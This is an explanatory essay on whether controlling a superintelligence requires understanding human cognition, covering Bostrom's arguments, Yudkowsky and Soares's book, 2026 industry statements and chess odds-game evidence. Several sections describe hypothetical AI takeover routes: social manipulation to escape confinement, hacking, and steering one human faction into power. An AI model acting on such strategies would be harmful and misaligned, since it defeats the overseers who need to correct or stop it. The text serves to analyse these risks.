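# Whether understanding human cognition is needed to control superintelligent systems

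## The question and the terms needed to judge it

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence as a hypothetical artificial system that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all domains of interest. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* argued that people would find such a system very hard to control and that it could take over the world in pursuit of its own goals. People who take that possibility seriously disagree about what they would have to know to stay in charge. Some hold the prerequisite claim, which is that nobody can control or outmatch a superintelligence without first understanding how human minds work. Others think the system would win no matter what people knew about themselves, and still others think engineers could control it without any science of the mind.

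Bostrom defines superintelligence by what a system can do, regardless of how it does it. Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* (2026) notes that there is no universally agreed technical threshold. Bostrom's definition also compares the machine with individual people. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, in *Bostrom flies by an issue that's very important*, objected that present-day humanity is already superintelligent relative to any one human, and that Bostrom is really interested in something able to outperform the entire human race. A system could beat every specialist at their own work and still be weaker than eight billion people with armies and power stations.

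Control here means people's lasting ability to direct, correct or stop a system. The ability has to last because an operator who can switch a system off today may be unable to do so once the system has learned to prevent it. People can seek control by limiting what the system can do, for instance by keeping it off any network, or by shaping its goals. Oversight is the part of control in which people check what a system does and act on what they find. Confining a system gives people some control even without oversight.

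*Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a premise-by-premise outline of Bostrom's argument, concludes that confining a superintelligence or otherwise limiting its capabilities would fail, because it would probably see ways of acting on the world that people do not. The only method with a chance of working is therefore to choose its motives.

### The advantages of a superintelligence

The usual case for machine superiority starts with speed. Bostrom put the peak rate of a biological neuron at about 200 signals a second and that of a modern microprocessor at about two billion cycles a second, a ratio of ten million. A brain runs a vast number of neurons in parallel, so we cannot infer from this ratio how much faster a machine would think. Anyone with enough hardware can also duplicate a trained program, while a human expert takes decades to raise and train. Added hardware can expand a machine's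 memory, and the machine can recall stored information exactly. Copies of one system could coordinate closely because they could start with the same goals and share what they learned directly. Finally, a system that was good at AI research could help to design a better successor, which could do the same in turn, a loop called recursive self-improvement.

Bostrom then asked which abilities would matter most to a machine trying to take control, and named six "cognitive superpowers". The reading-group summary *Superintelligence 8* gives their purposes roughly as follows.

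- Intelligence amplification lets the system make itself more intelligent.
- Strategizing lets it reach distant goals and overcome opposition.
- Social manipulation lets it win support, steer what people do and talk its way out of confinement.
- Hacking lets it steal computing power, money and infrastructure, or break out of confinement.
- Technology research lets it create weapons, surveillance and means of space transport.
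- Economic productivity lets it earn the money that the rest of the plan requires.

Each of these counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilization. That is a much higher bar than the one in the definition of superintelligence, so anyone who argues that a superintelligent machine would have superpowers has to explain how it would gain them. Bostrom's explanation relies on amplification, in which a system strong in AI research alone could build the social or strategic skills it lacked.

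The computer scientist Ernest Davis doubted that intelligence leads to power so readily. Bostrom had pointed to the small increase in brain size and complexity that let humans dominate other animals. Davis replied that a much larger increase earlier in evolution brought no comparable power. He suggested that a supercomputer might compare to a person as an elephant does to a mouse.

### From a decisive advantage to invincibility

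A decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term, is a lead large enough for one actor to achieve complete world domination if it chose to. The actor may be a state, a company or a machine. Whether a technology provides such a lead depends on the circumstances. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* gives the example of a technology that would have been enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 but might not be enough today.

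An actor with such a lead may not use it. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, pimpale finds a close historical analogue in the early Cold War, when only the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them. Several hawks, including senior officers, wanted a preventive war, but Eisenhower recoiled from the expected deaths. The lead may not have been decisive either. In the discussion under KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), one participant pointed out that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942.

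Whether a superintelligence would gain a lead of this kind depends largely on how fast it improves. If a system went from human level to far beyond it within hours or weeks, its rivals would have no time to respond. pimpale expects the current kind of AI to take months or years, with several projects rising together, and thinks a decisive lead is less likely in that case. Other obstacles to such a lead are that new weapons need physical experiments, secrets leak, and a victim may still be able to retaliate. In the 2014 discussion, the AI researcher Paul Christiano noted that even a 10,000-fold rise in productivity would give a project with a billion-dollar budget only a modest fraction of world output. He allowed that a rapid jump in capability could bring a decisive advantage, especially if it took the world by surprise.

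By contrast, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later became known for his AI forecasts, warned against picturing a conflict between robots and a united humanity. The Spanish conquered empires of millions in the Americas with a few hundred men and many local allies. He argued that an AI could likewise advise one human faction in a war and end up in charge. An AI could also do terrible harm without ruling anything, so Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, proposed a lower threshold, the "major strategic advantage", which is enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society.

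The invincibility claim, that no human action could stop or correct a superintelligence that opposed us, goes further than any of these. The title of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* comes close to it. The claim follows from the idea of a decisive strategic advantage only if we also assume that every superintelligence would gain such an advantage and keep it, and that nothing people did beforehand could make a difference. The last assumption is the hardest to defend, because people choose the hardware a system runs on, the training that shapes its aims and whether to build it at all. Bostrom devoted much of his book to preparation, which suggests he did not think it futile.

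### What "understanding human cognition" can mean

The phrase covers three kinds of knowledge, and a person can have any one of them without the others.

Mechanistic understanding is knowing how the brain produces thought and behaviour. Neuroscientists have only part of this understanding and are far from completing it. A predictive model forecasts what people will do, whether or not it explains why. For example, a program trained on past purchases may predict the next one very well without containing a theory of desire. Knowledge of human error is tested knowledge of when and how people misjudge, such as when they trust a wrong but fluent argument. Stage magicians have a lot of this knowledge, and they do not need neuroscience to use it.

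People who argue about superintelligence often confuse explaining how human cognition works with predicting how people will perform. It may be possible to predict when a human inspector will miss a fault, even though nobody can yet explain how a brain produces a thought.

### Five versions of the prerequisite claim, and its converse

The prerequisite claim also changes with the job that the understanding is supposed to do.

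1. People need it in order to know what superintelligence would be. On this view the human mind is our main example of general intelligence, and talk of exceeding it stays vague until someone has explained it. The natural reply is that a tester can measure performance without a theory of what produces it.
2. People need it to make human overseers reliable. Somebody has to judge the machine's work, and judges can be tired, flattered or fooled. Researchers use the term scalable oversight for methods that aim to let people check work that they could not do or fully follow themselves. Knowledge of human error is what such methods would draw on most.
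3. People need it to give the machine humane motives. Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" holds that intelligence and final goals are largely independent, so that a cleverer machine would not for that reason be a kinder one. If kindness in humans depends on particular mechanisms in the brain, engineers may have to know those mechanisms before they can build anything similar. This version asks for mechanistic understanding, the kind in shortest supply.
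4. People need it to raise human ability, so that they can keep up with the machine or at least solve the problem of controlling it. Bostrom's argument pulls both ways here. Enhanced people might be better at the control problem, yet enhancement is itself a path to superintelligence.
5. People need it to understand the machine itself. Psychology and neuroscience may supply concepts and methods for working out what goes on inside an AI model. How much they help depends on how far the machine's workings resemble ours.

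A converse claim is that a superintelligent system must understand humans to prevail over them. This is somewhat plausible for social manipulation and other strategies that depend on how people react, though a model that predicted people's behaviour without understanding them would be enough for these. The claim is much less plausible for hacking a power grid or designing a weapon. If it were true, human unpredictability would provide some defence, and people would have a reason to keep data about themselves away from powerful systems.

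### What would refute a claim of necessity

A condition is necessary for a result if the result never happens without it. It is sufficient if it guarantees the result, and merely helpful if it makes the result more likely. For example, fuel is necessary for driving a car but not sufficient, because the car also needs wheels. A map is merely helpful.

The prerequisite claim is that no method of controlling superintelligent systems can work without an understanding of human cognition. A single method that worked without this understanding would refute the claim. Failed methods cannot prove it, because the next method might succeed. A successful method that used knowledge of human cognition would only weakly support it, because another method might have worked without that knowledge. Such a success would show that the knowledge is useful, which is a weaker and more plausible claim.

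Knowledge of human error may be necessary for a method that relies on human judges and still be unnecessary for control, if some other method needs no judges. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro sketched such an alternative in a 2007 talk at Stanford, which a participant transcribed in the 2014 reading-group discussion. He said that people probably could not monitor machines that think faster than they do, but that AIs could monitor other AIs under a common constitution. If that worked without any knowledge of the human mind, the claim that control requires understanding human cognition would be false. Omohundro nevertheless wanted psychologists and sociologists to help design the arrangement.

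If the invincibility claim is true in its strict form, nothing people could do, even in advance, would give them control, so no kind of understanding would help. The prerequisite claim would then be true only in an empty sense, as a condition for something that cannot happen. Anyone who recommends studying the mind as a way to keep control therefore has to reject the strict form of invincibility. A ban on building superintelligence is separate from both claims, because it would remove the need for control rather than show how to achieve it.

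No one has shown that any method can control a superintelligence. The evidence comes from weaker systems, narrow tasks, formal proofs and studies of people, each of which can test only part of the claim that control requires understanding human cognition. A method that controls a weaker system without any science of the mind is a possible counterexample, but people can still dispute whether it would work on a far more capable system.

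### The question in late 2026

The issue reached a wide public in late 2026, when Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote on X that superintelligence "is arriving". Mint's *Elon Musk says 'super intelligence has arrived' as Meta AI chief warns* dates the post to 22 November, and TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes it at length. Wang found it hard to imagine people keeping control over unconstrained recursive self-improvement, or over a system "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". He also wrote that a future with more human agency was possible if the whole industry changed course, which stops short of the invincibility claim.

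Wang's evidence included a reported AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, which he attributed to an "alien mind that we don't understand". The proof was less certain than his post implied. The claim came from a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, and Common Dreams described it as unverified. Outlook India reported that the hypothesis remained unsolved, though Anthropic's model had improved a related bound from 41.6% to 67.2%. Elon Musk announced on the same day that superintelligence had already arrived. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein denied that it was coming at all and said the danger was the people who own the technology.

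Eight days later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. The limits could loosen as confidence in safety techniques increased "and as human capabilities grow". The company proposed setting them using perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. Measuring perplexity requires no theory of human thought, but perplexity alone does not show how far a model exceeds people.

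In early December the blogger thezvi argued in *Being Against Handoverism* that no AI company had a good plan for keeping people in charge, and that the only sound alternative he knew of was not to build superintelligent systems. He quoted Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who denied the charge that he wanted to surrender human decisions to machines. Amodei added that Anthropic did not expect it to be safe for its model Claude to build successive frontier models fully autonomously, "without meaningful human supervision or understanding".

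Wang, OpenAI and Amodei all worried about failing to understand the machine. None of them said the problem was a failure to understand the human mind. The closest examples are OpenAI's remark about growing human capabilities and Musk's support for technology that would amplify the brain with machine computation, but both concern raising human ability, not understanding the mind.

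## The 2025 dispute over whether intelligence must be defined first

In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which they argue that a superintelligent AI built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, and Soares is its president. Within days a review in The Atlantic objected that intelligence is not one measurable thing that more computing power can increase. David Stephen, who writes about the brain for Irish Tech News, replied that the critics had no science of human intelligence either. The exchange bears on the claim that people must understand the human mind before they can say what a superintelligence would be.

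### What Yudkowsky and Soares argue

They define intelligence by what it does, which they divide into prediction and steering. Prediction means anticipating what one will observe, and steering means acting to bring about a chosen outcome. By this definition, a superintelligence is a mind much better than any human at almost every prediction or steering problem. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, a page of the book's online supplement, compares intelligence with engines. A rocket engine, an electric motor and a hamster in a wheel have little in common inside, but all turn other forms of energy into motion.

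A tester can score predictions objectively, given the right rule. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that the sky is blue. If her score is the probability she gave to the actual outcome, she averages 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 by reporting 80% honestly. (The supplement gives 0.64, an arithmetic slip that does not affect the point.) She averages 0.8 by claiming to be certain, so the rule rewards false confidence. Scoring by the natural logarithm of the probability fixes this. She then averages about −0.50 if she reports 80%, −0.64 if she reports 95%, and minus infinity if she claims certainty, because she will sometimes be wrong. Developers train language models with this rule, and perplexity, the measure OpenAI suggested for its limits on superintelligence, is calculated from the same score.

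No comparable rule exists for the goals of steering. Two generals on opposite sides of a war may be equally skilled and want opposite results. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. Under this theorem, roughly, an agent that pursues outcomes without waste behaves as if it had probabilistic beliefs and a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how much the agent values it. The theorem does not specify which outcomes the agent values. More data and computing power will therefore tend to correct a machine's false predictions but will not by themselves correct its goals.

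Kraus (2025) sets out the rest of the argument in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*.

1. Someone will build a superintelligence unless others prevent it. Companies are trying to, they expect large profits, AI can speed up AI research, and no known law of physics keeps machines below the level of brains.
2. Its makers will not understand it. An automatic procedure adjusts billions of numbers until a model performs well, and nobody can read the model's future behaviour off those numbers. The authors call such systems "grown, not crafted".
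3. It will pursue goals. Training rewards success, and a system that succeeds at hard tasks has to keep working towards a result when something gets in the way.
4. Its goals will differ from the ones its makers intended. Evolution favoured humans who survived and reproduced, and humans ended up craving ice cream. Training a machine to be helpful could likewise leave it with strange goals that show only in new surroundings.
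5. It will do better by those goals if it takes the resources that people live on. People would then die even if the machine bore them no malice.
6. People would lose the conflict. Besides its advantages in speed, memory and copying, the machine could use science that nobody has yet discovered.
7. Engineers cannot solve the problem in time. As with a space probe, some faults would appear only after launch, when nobody could repair them.

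Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that governments should agree by treaty to shut down any research that could lead to superintelligence.

Much of this does not depend on what intelligence is. An opaque system with the wrong goals would be worrying whether or not we called it intelligent. Comparison with human ability matters mainly to the claims that someone will build a machine able to beat us and that we would then lose.

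The other steps also have weaknesses. Kraus points out that no engineer could pause evolution to run tests and make changes, as AI developers can. He also doubts there will be a sharp break between systems weak enough to study safely and the first one that could kill everyone. The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters* objects to the step about goals. Yudkowsky and Soares say that whether a chess program "wants" to win depends on how you define the word, but the essay maintains that much of their case makes sense only if machines acquire real intentions. They are right about chess, since anyone can predict that the program will defend its queen without settling whether it wants anything. It is less clear that this kind of goal-seeking carries over from a chessboard to the whole world.

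### The review and the reply

The Atlantic published Adam Becker's "The Useful Idiots of AI Doomsaying" on 19 September 2025. Religion News Service's *The grim satisfaction of AI doomsaying* quotes Becker as saying that prophets of doom serve the same interests as those who expect AI to solve every problem. He had already criticised Silicon Valley's grander ambitions in his book *More Everything Forever*, which Farrell (2025) reviewed that June in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*. Whether a prediction is true does not depend on whose interests it serves, so the case against the book Becker criticises in The Atlantic rests on his other objections.

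In the passages Stephen quotes, Becker complains that the authors treat intelligence as "a discrete, measurable concept" that grows with resources and processing power. Becker notes that Einstein was not a great novelist and that the chess champion Bobby Fischer was a paranoid conspiracy theorist. Most people can do many things that bats cannot, but nobody can naturally hunt by echolocation. Becker adds that the authors cite no scientific literature for their view of intelligence, because scientists have no consensus on it.

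The examples show that someone can be strong in one ability and weak in another. This is a problem for the view that intelligence is a single quantity, but not for the book's definition, which refers to almost every problem of prediction and steering and so allows for many separate abilities. Becker's complaint about evidence is harder to answer, because a definition establishes what would count as a superintelligence, not whether one is coming or what it could do.

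Stephen replied that there is no known science of how human intelligence works and no general definition of it. He argued that a critic who cannot say what human intelligence is has little standing to dismiss predictions about a non-biological kind. This is a fair answer to anyone who claims to know that machines cannot surpass people, but it gives no reason to think that they will. If neither side has the science, both have to argue from something else, such as what AI models can already do. Stephen does some of this when he says that chatbots have access to vast knowledge and can describe how to use it, though he concedes that they cannot yet act on much of it.

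He also proposes a science to fill the gap. Stephen defines intelligence as using what one knows to get expected, desired or advantageous outcomes. He counts having the idea of a chair as memory and using the chair as intelligence. He locates both in sets of electrical and chemical signals within clusters of neurons. In his account, a memory may lie where a set ends, and intelligence comes from how signals cross between sets. In an earlier 2025 article, he described "thick sets", each of which collects what many similar things have in common, so that one set represents doors in general. He thinks this explains why a brain needs less space and energy than a computer and learns from fewer examples.

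All of this is conjecture. Stephen uses the words "theorized" and "conceptualized", and he cites no experiment that supports it. Neuroscientists agree that neurons work through electrical and chemical signals. But the same signals also serve memory and emotion, so pointing to them does not explain what makes a process intelligent. In early 2026 Stephen called the difference between intelligence and these other functions "a working question". To make the idea of thick sets testable, he would have to say which brain recordings would count against it.

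In the 2026 article, Stephen also attacked a research unit at MIT for studying brains and machines together. He wants research on human intelligence kept strictly apart from AI, so that it helps people solve problems without machines. Only months earlier, he had proposed copying thick sets into computer memory as a step towards a "mini-superintelligence".

His definition does not depend on any of this brain science. Using knowledge to get desired outcomes is very close to what Yudkowsky and Soares call steering, and an observer can check, without recording neural activity, whether a person or a program does it.

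### Whether "smarter than humans" means anything

Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of Wired, made Becker's objection at greater length in 2017. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published in The Technium, he called "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept. Nobody has a measure that ranks a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. A squirrel can remember for years where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is dim in other respects. Kelly expects AI to produce many new kinds of mind, each strong in some ways and weak in others. He also thinks that no designer can optimise everything at once, so specialised machines will outperform one meant to do everything.

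Two years later IEEE Spectrum published an answer by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*. Russell pointed out that a machine could exceed people on every relevant dimension at once. We could then say the machine was ahead without adding up its scores or deciding which dimensions matter most. Kelly is right that many pairs of minds cannot be ranked this way, but it does not follow that none can.

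In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, the blogger Scott Alexander recalls a 2017 parody by Garfinkel and colleagues that used Kelly's style of reasoning to argue that machines could never be larger than humans. A snake is long but only a few inches tall, and a bubble has a large surface but contains hardly any matter. "Larger" therefore has no single meaning, but a cruise ship is still bigger than a person.

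Kelly's point about trade-offs is more serious, because it is a reason to doubt that anyone will build a machine that is better than humans at everything. But trade-offs limit designs that draw on the same resources, and a data centre uses far more electricity and hardware than a brain. An AI model can also use a calculator for calculations, so it does not have to be good at everything itself.

Russell thought that a machine could be dangerous without being better than humans at everything. Chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, even for strings of digits. By Kelly's standard, humans are therefore not smarter than chimpanzees, yet chimpanzees survive only because humans let them. *Doesn’t intelligence consist of multiple skills?*, another page of the book's supplement, makes the similar point that it is silly to call two siblings equal if one is better at a single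 thing and the other at two thousand. Counting skills is crude, since someone has to decide what counts as one skill and some skills matter far more than others. The chimpanzee example avoids that problem, but humans had already won before it could show which abilities mattered. Kelly conceded that he could be wrong and that the chance of a superhuman AI was greater than zero.

### Measuring, building and fearing without a theory

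Farmers improved their livestock long before anyone knew about genes. Robert Bakewell, an English breeder who died in 1795, produced sheep that fattened unusually fast. Seventy years later, Gregor Mendel presented the experiments on peas that became the basis of genetics.

Suppose a breeder has a flock whose fleeces weigh 4 kg on average. The breeder weighs each fleece, breeds only from sheep whose fleeces average 5 kg, and finds that their offspring's fleeces average 4.4 kg. A modern geneticist would write R = h²S, where S is the parents' lead over the flock (1 kg), R is the gain in the next generation (0.4 kg), and h² is the heritability, the share of the lead that parents pass on (0.4). The breeder can get the same result with scales and no concept of heritability, and can repeat the process every year.

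So people can measure and strengthen a trait without a theory of it. AI developers do something similar when they score a model's output and adjust the model's parameters until the score improves. In *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?* Yudkowsky and Soares use the example of fire, which people made before they understood the chemistry of combustion.

Breeding also shows what can go wrong when people don't know how a thing works. Bakewell's sheep produced very fatty meat and relatively few lambs, and people who bred dogs for flat faces got dogs that struggle to breathe. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI training to produce similar surprises. Breeders could tolerate bad results because they could see them and stop breeding from the animal, but the makers of a superintelligence might not get that chance. Selective breeding is therefore good evidence that people can create something powerful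 without understanding it, but not that they could control it.

People can fear something without having a theory of it. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a forest fire will burn someone caught in it whether or not they know any chemistry. But people know from experience what fire does, and nobody has seen a superintelligence, so fear of one has to rest on extrapolation from weaker systems. That is possible only if someone can measure those systems.

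Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 167 (Epoch AI, *GPT-6 Astra*, September 2026) and GPT-4, released in March 2023, a score of 125.8. The scale's zero is arbitrary, as in Celsius, so the index can show that one model is ahead of another but can't give a meaning to Alexandr Wang's phrase "1000x smarter".

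A single number is useful because models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. Alexander cites a study by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which one factor explained about 80% of the variation in AI models' benchmark scores, on subjects from grammar to software engineering. More data and computing power improve most of a model's scores at once, which would produce the same pattern, so the study does not prove that the models contain one thing called intelligence.

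Alexander was replying to the psychologist Steven Pinker, who had argued that any intelligent system is good at some problems and not others. Alexander agrees that today's models are uneven, but argues that if every ability keeps improving, even the weakest will eventually pass the human level. He sees no reason why progress should stop just short of it. For example, he recalls that GPT-3 could not say how many trophies are on a table after someone adds one to two, whereas GPT-4 could. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* criticises the usual account of AI as progressing from narrow to human-level to superintelligent, but comparisons like Alexander's do not depend on that account.

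Intelligence can be formally defined without reference to the human mind or brain, as Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter did in 2007. They score an agent π by the sum, over every computable environment μ, of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ). V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, and K is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simpler environments count for more. The sum can't be calculated exactly, because no program can work out K in every case, but the definition is still meaningful.

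People can therefore say what a superintelligence would be, and measure progress towards one, without first understanding human cognition. Yudkowsky and Soares do accept the weaker claim that a better understanding of general intelligence might improve the chances of making it safe. In *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?* they admit that there is no mature theory of generality, the ability to learn and solve new kinds of problems, and they wish that humanity understood general intelligence better before trying to build it. They mean general intelligence in any form, of which the human brain is one example.

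### From test scores to power

A benchmark score measures how well a model solves test problems, not whether it could defeat people who resist it, as the book's argument requires. Kelly calls the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress "thinkism". Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still need a particle collider to learn more about subatomic particles. Greater intelligence would not make a cell's metabolism run faster either, and a simulation can run faster than a real cell only by leaving something out.

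Yudkowsky and Soares reply, as Kraus reports, that a superintelligence would extract more from existing data, design its technology to work despite remaining uncertainties, and use its first experiments to build faster laboratories. Kraus accepts that this could greatly speed up research, but he doubts that a moderately superhuman system could easily invent microscopic factories that copy themselves, as the machine in the book's story does. Better security at AI companies and biology laboratories would also hinder such a system, and other AI systems might oppose it.

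An opinion piece in the South African publication ITWeb stresses that a model's performance depends on data centres, electricity, software and people who correct its errors. That dependence gives people some power over the model as long as they control what it needs.

Another page of the book's supplement, *Isn't intelligence overrated?*, replies to critics who equate intelligence with book learning. Yudkowsky and Soares use the word for everything that separates human brains from mouse brains, including an orator's charisma and a soldier's skill at aiming a rifle. A superintelligence in that broad sense would clearly be a formidable opponent, but a high score in mathematics or programming is weak evidence that a system is close to being one. If the word means only top scores on tests, AI companies may be close to building a superintelligence, but someone still has to show how it would turn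 those scores into power. A theory of the human brain would not settle that question. Contests in which people try to stop a machine from winning provide more direct evidence, though the clearest ones so far have been board games.

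## What superhuman chess and Go programs show about invincibility

A beginner playing a chess grandmaster cannot predict which moves will beat him, but he can safely predict that he will lose. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, compared a fight between humanity and a superhuman AI to such a game. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal reports Miles's argument that working through the details of the fight is pointless because nobody can expect to beat a superior opponent.

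The comparison is right about chess. To foresee a grandmaster's moves, the beginner would have to choose moves as well as a grandmaster does, and then he would not be a beginner. To foresee the result, he only needs to know how often players of one strength beat players of another. Chess federations summarise those records in Elo ratings. For a player rated d points above an opponent,

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

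where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. With a gap of 400 points, 10^(−1) is 0.1, so the stronger player expects 1/1.1, or about 0.91 points per game. With a gap of 800 points, the figure is 1/1.01, or about 0.99. Each further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten.

titotal puts his own rating at about 1100 and that of the chess program Stockfish 14 at 3549, which gives him one chance in 1.3 million. Nobody could play enough games to check such a figure, and he suspects that his best hope would be to stumble on a bug. But the general forecast is safe, and nobody needs a theory of how either player thinks in order to make it.

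The essay *AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent* applies the same reasoning to everything people do. It argues that a machine could take control without extraordinary powers, by very consistently making slightly better decisions than people. Its example is a video game where every 1,500 rating points triple the odds of winning, so a player 12,000 points above the average has odds of 3^8, or 6,561 to 1, of beating an average player. That is a large advantage, though small advantages do add up. A player who wins 55% of games, with no draws, will win most of a 101-game match about 84% of the time. A larger problem is that the essay defines intelligence as the ability to choose what happens despite opposition. A more intelligent machine then wins by definition, but high test scores would not show that a machine was intelligent in that sense.

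An Elo forecast also assumes that both players start with the same pieces and that someone who can beat a very strong player can beat a weak one, but neither is always true.

### Playing without a queen

Chess players of unequal strength sometimes even up a game by removing some of the stronger player's pieces, which is called giving odds. titotal removed Stockfish's queen, played against it on Lichess's strongest setting, and won nine games out of ten. He avoided complications and exchanged pieces whenever he could. By the usual count, in which a queen is worth 9 points, he started with 39 points to Stockfish's 30, a 30% advantage. If both sides lose all their bishops and knights, worth 12 points a side, the count becomes 27 to 18, a 50% advantage.

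Winning with smaller handicaps was much harder. titotal won two of four games when Stockfish played without its bishops. When it played without a rook, he needed about 50 games to win one, because a rook starts in the corner and does little until late in the game. By then Stockfish had usually made up most of the difference.

However, Stockfish was not built for such games. A commenter on the Alignment Forum's copy of *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* repeated the writer Gwern's objection that chess programs do not train on positions with unequal material. The commenter thought a proper study would at least have to retrain them.

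Volunteers have since done this with Leela Chess Zero, a free program that learned chess by playing against itself. According to *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, they started with a setting called contempt, which makes the program play as if its opponent were weaker, and got much better results once they trained networks for particular handicaps. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) reports that they trained the network for games without a knight on games against a program that imitated strong human players.

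A change in how Leela looks ahead brought a further gain. The program builds a tree of possible moves and replies, and the more positions it examines, the better the replies it expects from its opponent. This is normally an advantage, but a program that is a queen down needs its opponent to make mistakes, and a deep search leads it to reject traps that a person might fall into. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) fixed this by freezing the opponent's expected replies early in the search. Suppose the program has examined a position five times from the opponent's side, choosing a capture three times and a retreat twice. If replies are frozen after five examinations, the program then assumes that the opponent captures 60% of the time, even if a deeper search would show that capturing loses. It still searches its own moves as deeply as it can.

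Joshi tested both methods by having Leela play without a queen against a fixed opponent. With the ordinary search, Leela won 35% of games when it examined 800 positions per move but only 25% when it examined 20,000. With the new method, its win rate rose from 58% to 82%. Against people online, the new method added about 150 points to Leela's rating.

An estimate of how opponents go wrong can help a machine overcome a material disadvantage. This somewhat supports the idea that a machine would need to understand people to defeat them, but the understanding involved is very limited. Joshi's method treats the program's own quick initial assessments as a forecast of the opponent's play. Some of Leela's tactics do not depend on the opponent being human. For instance, it avoids even trades because being behind 9 to 8 is better than being behind 5 to 4.

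That last point comes from *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025) by Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who helps run the programs. Kaufman also gives their scores against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best fast-chess players. The table below adds Marcogio9's report of an unofficial match with the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, a set of slow games from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), and a prize challenge from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026).

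| Human side | What Leela gave up | Time per player | Score (Leela first) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenderman | knight | 15 min + 10 s a move | 15–3 |
| Nakamura | knight | a few minutes | 14–2 |
| Nakamura | rook | 3 min + 2 s a move | 9½–4½ |
| Nakamura | queen | bullet (the fastest format) | drawn match |
| 17 players in Jerusalem | rook | 90 min + 30 s a move | 22–9 |
| Jeffery Xiong | queen, in return for a knight | mainly 3 min + 1 s a move | 14–20 |

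Joshi writes that before 2023, even the best programs could not consistently beat players rated above 2000 when giving odds. By the end of 2025, according to Leela Chess Zero, a person needed to be nearly as strong as an international master (the title below grandmaster) to break even in fast games against Leela playing without its queen. So titotal's easy wins reflect Stockfish's training more than how much an extra queen helps against a machine prepared to play without one.

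In 2026, Leela could still lose to a grandmaster if its handicap was large enough. The organisers offered $300 to the first strong titled player to come out ahead over 30 games in which Leela gave up its queen for a knight. Leela scored more than 86% against the strongest entrants in the first 300 games, so the organisers allowed a little more time. Xiong, a grandmaster, then won the prize, despite losing more games than he won on his first day. He said it had helped to practise even faster games against a version of Leela without a queen. The runner-up scored 25–32, and nobody else came close.

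The time people had to think mattered almost as much as the pieces Leela gave up. The Elo formula can be used to work out a performance rating from a set of results. The Jerusalem players had an average rating of 2166 and lost 22–9 to Leela playing without a rook, so Leela performed 400 × log10(22/9), or about 155 points, above them, at 2321. In three-minute games against some of the world's top 50 grandmasters, also without a rook, it performed at 2909. Leela's rating was almost 600 points lower in Jerusalem because people make fewer mistakes when they have time to check their moves. Even with that time, nobody in Jerusalem won with an accuracy below 97%, as measured by Lichess. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates from these games that a person needs a rating of about 2400 to break even in slow chess if Leela lacks a rook, and about 2600 if it lacks a knight.

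### Hoel's unwinnable games

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel uses handicaps to argue against invincibility in general. In The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, he imagines a machine a hundred times smarter than people at every kind of problem. A casual chess player like Hoel could beat it if it had only a king and pawns. In StarCraft, a video game in which players gather resources and build armies, he would expect the machine to win from an equal start, but he thinks great human players would probably win consistently if they had a 30-second head start. The machine might think a hundred times faster, but the game would not run any faster for it.

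Hoel calls the real contest "Conquer the World". A lone agent has to defeat every nation on Earth with whatever resources it has at the start. He compares this to beginning StarCraft with a single worker while the opponent's bases cover the whole map. He concludes that no strategy can reliably win, partly because chaotic systems are hard to predict.

Hoel must be right about the king and pawns, since some handicap is always large enough. His claim about StarCraft is a guess, and people making similar guesses about chess have misjudged how large the handicap has to be. In Jerusalem, titled players with an extra rook won only 3 of their 17 slow games, though for decades it had seemed obvious that a master with that advantage would beat any program.

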